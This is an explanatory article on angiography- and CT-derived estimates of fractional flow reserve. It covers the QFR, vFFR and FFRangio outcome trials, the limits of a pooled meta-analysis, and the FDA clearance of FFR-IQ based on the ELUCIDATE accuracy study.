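The earlier accuracy studies would not have predicted which estimates passed their randomised trials. In *Vessel fractional flow reserve (vFFR) for the assessment of stenosis severity*, vFFR differed from FFR by 0.003 on average with an SD of 0.064, almost the same scatter as QFR had in its validation studies. When the QFR result came out, Daemen expected the various products to perform about the same.

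Sarwar, Daniyal and colleagues (2026), in *Angiography-derived versus pressure-wire–based physiological assessment to guide percutaneous coronary intervention*, argue that the trials' results differ because of the software used. vFFR and FFRangio, unlike QFR, use the pressure measured in each patient's aorta. When they grouped the trials this way, the results differed by more than chance would readily explain. They describe QFR as assuming a fixed, average flow, although the standard version estimates each patient's flow by counting image frames.

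However, the analysis includes only one QFR trial, FAVOR III Europe, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other differences between the trials. About 34% of patients in FAVOR III Europe had a recent acute episode, compared with 19% in FAST III and 9% in ALL-RISE. Its FFR group also had an unusually low event rate of 4.2%, against 7.5% and 7.1% in the wire groups of the later trials, while the 6.7% in its QFR group was close to the later results. The trials defined their outcomes differently, so this comparison is rough, but the FFR group may have had few events by chance, which would make QFR look worse than it is.

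The meta-analysis of four trials adds PROVISION, a Japanese trial of FFRangio with 401 patients, to the three larger trials and finds a relative risk of events of 1.07 (0.91 to 1.27). At the upper limit, about 2 more patients in every 100 would have an event, which is within the margins used in the three larger trials. But this average may not describe any of the products, because it mixes two-year results for QFR with one-year results for the others and includes a product that failed its own trial. The paper also cautions that the absence of a significant difference does not prove non-inferiority, because the meta-analysis had no margin fixed in advance.

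It also estimates that a firm conclusion about events would take about 75,000 patients. At an event rate of 7.5%, a trial of that size could detect a difference of about half a percentage point. Such precision is needed only if a harm that small would matter, and the trials had already accepted margins six or seven times as large.

A second trial of the same product would be more useful than pooling more results across different products. *Non-invasive vessel fractional flow reserve versus fractional flow reserve guidance* already provides a protocol for vFFR.

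### FFR-IQ, cleared on accuracy

Regulators don't always require an outcome trial. In October 2026 the company Elucid announced that the FDA had cleared FFR-IQ, which estimates FFR from a CT scan of the heart and accounts for the composition of the fatty deposits in the artery wall. Unlike QFR, it needs no catheter. Hodson (2026) reports that in the supporting study the software detected 92.2% of cases with a low FFR (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 93.1% of the others (its specificity). The FDA used its 510(k) route, in which a company shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

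The ELUCIDATE study was observational and enrolled 439 people who had already had both a CT scan and a wire measurement, according to Tundra Space's *ELUCIDATE FFRct Study*. TrialX's *elucidate ffrct study* lists poor-quality scans and non-diagnostic tests among the exclusions. These exclusions suit a study of how well the calculation works, but a hospital also has to deal with scans that the software can't use. If one scan in ten were unusable, the software would detect only 83% of all patients with a low FFR.

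Everyone in the study had seemed ill enough for a doctor to send them for a catheter and measure an artery with the wire. FFR-IQ is meant to help decide who needs the catheter, so doctors will also use it on people with milder disease. At the reported accuracy, about 90% of positive results are correct if 40% of patients have a low FFR, but only 60% are correct if 10% do.

The QFR trials are a reason for caution about these percentages, because figures in the low nineties have preceded both success and failure in outcome trials. FFRangio had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91% in an earlier study and later passed its outcome trial. QFR had an accuracy of 92.7% in one of its validation studies, but another company's version of it failed its outcome trial.

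The natural comparator for a CT-based estimate is a CT scan without it, because the decision is whether to use a catheter at all. The FUSION trial made that comparison for CT-derived FFR. AJMC's *FFRCT Helps Cut Unnecessary Heart Angiograms by 44%* (2026) reports that adding the estimate to the scan reduced the number of catheter examinations that found no serious narrowing, without changing the number of patients who went on to have a stent or bypass. FUSION's results were published before the FDA cleared FFR-IQ, so they can't simply be attributed to the new software. ELUCIDATE could not have shown such a reduction, because all its participants had already had the catheter examination.
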